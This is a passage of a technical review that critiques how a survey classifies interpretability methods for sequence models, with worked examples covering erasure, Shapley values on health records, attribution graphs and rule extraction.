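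A surrogate is a complete model, so the kind of explanation it provides depends on how someone uses it. *Demystifying the Black Box*, a clinical review, lists three kinds of explanation from mimic learning: feature importance, curves of risk against a single variable, and the structure of the trees. The survey *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) instead puts surrogates in a separate class, "proxy".

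The other surrogates Shickel and Rashidi list include simpler models that Krakovna and Doshi-Velez trained to reproduce an LSTM's hidden states, which is closer to network analysis. Wu and colleagues also trained decision trees to predict a network's output, but they used the trees to regularize the network, which means constraining how it is trained. It is therefore odd that the review marks the whole subgroup as needing no change to the model.

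### Hidden units outside network analysis

Three studies of hidden units appear in groups meant for explaining predictions. The best known is Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, which Shickel and Rashidi classify as sequential saliency. With *S* as the negative log-probability of the correct label, the importance of a unit *d* is the average over a collection of texts of

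(*S* without *d* − *S*) / *S*

Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and setting the unit to zero reduces this to 0.4. Then *S* rises from 0.105 to 0.916, and the score for that text is 7.7. (The published formula subtracts in the opposite order. No score could then exceed 1, yet the word "masterpiece" scores 104 for one model, so the order must be a mistake.)

Li and colleagues applied this method to each number in a word's embedding and to each hidden unit. With GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings that here had 50 numbers per word, the 31st number dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the model, the 26th number became dominant. When they removed both, importance spread over most of the other numbers and performance did not drop. Both numbers correlated with word frequency. A high score therefore shows that one trained model depends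 on a number, but a retrained model may do just as well without it.

None of these results concerns a position in a text, but the same formula can also score a word, with or without the averaging. In a negative review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance", "revelatory" scored −0.90, meaning the model did better without it. Shickel and Rashidi's account of sequential saliency concerns "a *single* sample", so only scores for single sentences fit it.

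Moving the hidden-unit scores to network analysis would not fully solve the problem, because network analysis describes what a unit responds to, while erasure measures how it affects the output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out a theory of mechanistic interpretability, calls the same operation ablation and defines success more strictly. For example, erasing the concept "dog" from an image-captioning model should spoil its captions for pictures of dogs and leave its other behaviour unchanged. An average over a collection of texts does not measure such side effects.

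Kale, Che and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Phenotype Discovery via Deep Networks*, appear in the review twice, under maximum activation in network analysis and under causality in sequential saliency. They trained networks on intensive-care time series, including 8,500 from a children's hospital with 13 variables each. For each hidden unit *h* and outcome *y*, such as a diagnosis, they compared two explanations of the relationship:

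*y* = ρ*h* + noise,  or  *h* = ρ*y* + noise

If the values do not follow a bell curve and the noise is independent of the supposed cause, one causal direction should fit the data better than the other. Kale and colleagues kept the units for which "unit causes outcome" fitted better, then displayed the patterns associated with them. According to Shickel and Rashidi, each pattern was the average of the records that activated a unit most strongly. The pattern for septic shock had very irregular vital signs and a low score on a consciousness scale.

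This method uses many patients and does not score the time steps of any one record, so it's hard to see why it belongs in sequential saliency. The word "causality" is also misleading, because the test relates the units to the patients' recorded outcomes, not to the network's predictions, and does not measure how strong the relationship is. For septic shock the direction seems backwards too, because the illness causes the abnormal readings. Kale and colleagues' list of future work includes thinking deeply about what causality means in this setting.

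Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization*, trained networks to tell from brain recordings whether a person was moving, or imagining moving, the left hand, right hand or feet, or was at rest. They wanted to find out whether the networks had learned that the strength of certain brain rhythms differs between movements, as earlier research had established. To do this, they measured each rhythm's strength in the part of the recording that fed into a unit and correlated it with the unit's output. They compared the correlations with those in an untrained network, since a unit with random weights may also respond to strong rhythms.

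Shickel and Rashidi classify Schirrmeister and colleagues' analysis as model approximation, perhaps because their review describes it as checking whether the network was "approximating" known features. But Schirrmeister and colleagues trained no surrogate for this analysis. It describes what units respond to, which fits the review's definition of network analysis.

A correlation could also arise because the unit responds to something else that varies with the rhythm. Schirrmeister and colleagues therefore added a method that changes the strength of a rhythm in the input and measures the change in the prediction. This method explains predictions rather than units. It produces a scalp map for each frequency band, showing which electrodes and rhythms mattered but not when.

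### Three questions mixed in the groups

These cases suggest a diagnosis, which is an inference from the examples and not something Shickel and Rashidi propose. Their groups combine the answers to three separate questions:

- Does the method explain a component of the model or a prediction?
- Does the explanation concern one input or many?
- Does it divide the input by position, by variable or by both?

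Network analysis explains a component of the network across many inputs, but its definition does not specify how the explanation is broken down. Sequential saliency explains a prediction for one input, with scores by position. The definition of multivariate attribution requires scores for separate variables but does not specify whether they concern one input or many.

| Method | Explains | Inputs | Divides the input by | Group in the review |
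|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | Prediction | One | Position or both | Multivariate attribution |
| Mimic learning, importance scores | Prediction | Many | Both | Multivariate attribution |
| Erasure of hidden units | Component | Many | Neither | Sequential saliency |
| Erasure of words, averaged | Prediction | Many | Neither (by word) | Sequential saliency |
| Erasure of words, one sentence | Prediction | One | Position | Sequential saliency |
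| Kale and colleagues' causal units | Component | Many | Both | Network analysis and sequential saliency |
| Unit correlations in brain recordings | Component | Many | Variable and frequency | Multivariate attribution |
| Changed rhythms in brain recordings | Prediction | Many | Variable and frequency | Not discussed |

Two combinations have no label. One is a prediction explained over many inputs without separate variables, such as the average effect of erasing the word "masterpiece". Shickel and Rashidi put it in sequential saliency because no other group fits better. The other is a component explained for one input, such as what one memory cell contributed to a patient's predicted risk of 70 per cent. Activation patching can provide this kind of explanation.

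The three questions don't fully classify every method. "Component" covers both what a unit responds to and how it affects the output, which Kale and colleagues address in two separate steps. The third question has no answer for rhythms, because a frequency is neither a time step nor a variable. Because the questions concern only what a method explains, surrogates and gradients can have the same answers even though their chances of being faithful differ greatly.

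### One patient history, two encodings

Whether an input has separate variables can depend on how a programmer stores it. The medical history from the start of this report's examples has five codes over three visits. Suppose that Shapley values, calculated against an empty history, divide the predicted risk of heart failure like this (the scores are invented):

| | High blood pressure | Diabetes | Shortness of breath | Swelling |
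|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | 0.02 | – | – | – |
| January 2013 | 0.03 | 0.05 | – | – |
| February 2013 | – | – | 0.12 | 0.08 |

RETAIN receives a history as a table with a row for each visit and a column for each code. This input is multivariate, so the scores are multivariate attribution. A programmer could instead write the history as a single stream: high blood pressure, high blood pressure, diabetes, shortness of breath, swelling. This input is univariate, with one code at each of five positions, so the scores 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.08 are sequential saliency. If the models for the two formats predict the same risk for every subset of the five codes, their Shapley values are identical.

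Streams of this kind are now common because they suit transformers designed for text. BEHRT, a 2020 transformer for health records, gives every diagnosis its own position and attaches the patient's age and a visit number. The input still shows which diagnoses belong to the same visit, so it loses little of the patient's history except the arrangement in columns.

Delphi-2M works on a similar stream of diagnoses with ages. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025), Shmatko, Jung and colleagues trained it on data from about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. They explained it in two main ways. They used Shapley values to estimate how much each earlier entry in a person's history raised or lowered the predicted rate of a disease, and combined these values over many people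 to show how a diagnosis's influence changed with time. They also mapped the model's learned disease embeddings and found that related diseases formed clusters.

The Shapley values for one person count as sequential saliency, although the same calculation on a visit-by-code table would be multivariate attribution. The combined values have no clear group. The map of embeddings belongs in network analysis, because Shickel and Rashidi treat inspecting word embeddings as weight inspection. A reader looking up Delphi-2M by group would have to check at least two groups, and would miss the Shapley values if they expected to find medical codes under multivariate attribution.

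The encoding can also change what an explanation can show. A table has a cell even for each code that a patient does not have. If the baseline is an average patient instead of an empty history, the absence of diabetes in March 2012 can have its own score, perhaps because it lowered the risk. An ordinary stream has no position for a diagnosis that never occurred. The earlier experiment with reshaped images of digits found that layout can also affect the quality of saliency maps, though each layout had its own trained network. The choice of encoding therefore affects more than labels, but the user's question is the same for two encodings of one history.

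### Attribution graphs: the model's parts on one prompt

The unlabelled combination of a component and a single input became much more important in 2025, when Anthropic published a method for drawing the intermediate steps between a prompt and a language model's next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and its companion, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of features connected by arrows, each with a number showing the strength of the effect.

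The method builds on the transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward step, which processes each position separately. An autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder uses a few active features to predict the feedforward step's output from its input. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the feedforward outputs of that layer and all later ones.

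The researchers then build a graph for one prompt:

1. They replace the feedforward steps with the transcoder's features.
2. They fix the attention weights at the values the original model used on this prompt.
3. They add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original calculation, so that the final output matches exactly.
4. They calculate the direct effect of each active feature on later features and on the output.
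5. They remove the features and arrows that matter least, and group similar features by hand.

With the attention weights fixed, each direct effect is a simple product of the earlier feature's activity and a connection weight. Suppose a feature for "Texas" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.3 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes 0.6. If a feature that promotes names of capitals has an activity of 1.5 and a weight of 0.4, it contributes another 0.6. (These numbers are invented.)

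The words come from a real example in which the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated others that promote the name of a capital, and both routes led to "Austin". Dallas was also connected to Austin more directly. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California taken from another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento".

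A saliency method might give "Dallas" and "capital" high scores, but it would not show that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. Maximum activation could identify a Texas feature without showing that it affected this answer. An attribution graph shows both the Texas feature and its effect on the answer. It does not fit into a single group in Shickel and Rashidi's scheme because it explains both the model's components and its prediction for one input, and traces both back to positions in the prompt.

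The researchers say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are selected successes. The error terms have no interpretation, so a graph in which they contribute heavily explains little. Fixing the attention weights leaves out why the model attended to those positions, which can be the most interesting part of the calculation. Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) addressed this gap by dividing an attention score among pairs of features. The replacement may also reach the right output by a different route from the original, a weakness it shares with mimic learning. Interventions such as the California test reduce this risk for the features they change.

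A graph also describes only one prompt, so it can't establish that the model always finds a capital this way. Combining many graphs into a general account of the model is much harder than drawing a single graph.

*NVExplain*, a simpler method for forecasting, also mixes parts and positions. It passes a moving window of the series through the model and measures how much the hidden state changes at each step. It turns these changes into a score for each past time step and each future step of the forecast. The method reads hidden states, as much of network analysis does, but returns something like a saliency map. However, it doesn't measure how a hidden state affects the forecast, and the horizon affects the scores only through a decay rate that the designers choose.

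Even so, in the replacement test described earlier, its scores passed for 88.9 per cent of forecast steps on exchange rates and 96.3 per cent on weather, more than TimeSHAP or integrated gradients. The published formula adds up movements from the present back to the time step being scored. None of these movements can be negative, so an older step can never score lower than a newer one. But the map for the weather data concentrates on recent steps, which suggests that the formula and the software differ.

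*NVExplain* can also fit a sparse weighted sum around the prediction, much like LIME, to give a more readable summary. This lowered the pass rate on all four datasets, for example from 88.9 to 59.9 per cent on exchange rates. The researchers attribute the drop to forecasts that depend on the past in strongly nonlinear ways, and advise using the summary only when a straight-line approximation fits well.

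### PHAR: attribution scores rewritten as rules

An explanation can also move between groups after a method has produced it. Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, start from the scores that LIME or SHAP gives to each reading and turn them into rules. PHAR selects the readings with the highest scores, then looks for a range of values within which changing them leaves the prediction the same. For the intensive-care patient, the result might be:

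IF blood pressure at hour 6 is above 80 and at most 95, AND heart rate at hour 5 is above 105 and at most 120, THEN high risk.

Each rule has a coverage and a confidence. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients meet both conditions and the model rates 45 of those 50 as high-risk. The rule's coverage is 5 per cent and its confidence is 90 per cent.

The scores behind this rule are multivariate attribution for one patient, but the rule applies to every patient who meets its conditions. The rule also gives a range of blood pressure values that would have led to the same prediction, which a high score does not show. However, it omits the relative importance of the two readings. Shickel and Rashidi have no group for rules, although they include decision trees that imitate a network.

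PHAR can also combine rules based on LIME and SHAP with rules from Anchor, which searches for them directly, and rules written by experts. It can keep all the conditions in these rules, keep only those the rules share, or weight them by coverage, confidence and length. Mozolewski and colleagues report that PHAR performs about as well as Anchor, handles long series more efficiently and covers more cases.

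They present the combined rule as a way to resolve conflicts between explanations. This is convenient for readers, but it can hide useful information. If LIME selects heart rate and SHAP selects blood pressure, the disagreement is a warning that at least one of them may be wrong about the model. High confidence doesn't remove that doubt, because heart rate and blood pressure usually change together in very sick patients. A rule about blood pressure could therefore predict the output of a model that uses only heart rate.

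### Is the overlap harmless?

One defense of the three groups is that they serve as an index, where a method that answers two questions should be easy to find under both. Shickel and Rashidi wrote for practitioners who have a question and need a method, so a few unclear boundaries may not hinder them. A doctor who wants to know which vital signs mattered will look under multivariate attribution and find relevance propagation there, whatever else it can do.

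This is a good defence of attention's two entries. It works less well for methods with only one entry, because readers who look in the other group won't find them. An engineer who wants to know which hidden units a model depends on would look under network analysis and miss erasure, which is one of the most direct ways to find out. Adding the missing entries would fix this without changing the groups.

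A reader can also find the right group but misread the explanation, which is a more serious mistake and one that extra entries would not prevent. Mimic learning and relevance propagation are both under multivariate attribution, a name that does not indicate whether a score describes one prediction or many. Both methods can give mean airway pressure on day 1 a high score. The relevance propagation score concerns one child's prediction, but the mimic learning score summarizes the trees' behaviour over hundreds of children, so the pressure may have had no effect on the prediction for the child in front of the doctor.

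Overlap can also distort comparisons between methods. Gradient saliency and relevance propagation can both score every reading of the same patient, so researchers can test them on the same data, as they did with gradients and DeepLIFT in the synthetic benchmarks. Comparing methods only within each of Shickel and Rashidi's groups would separate these two and instead match relevance propagation with GRU-D's decay rates, which are the same for every patient.
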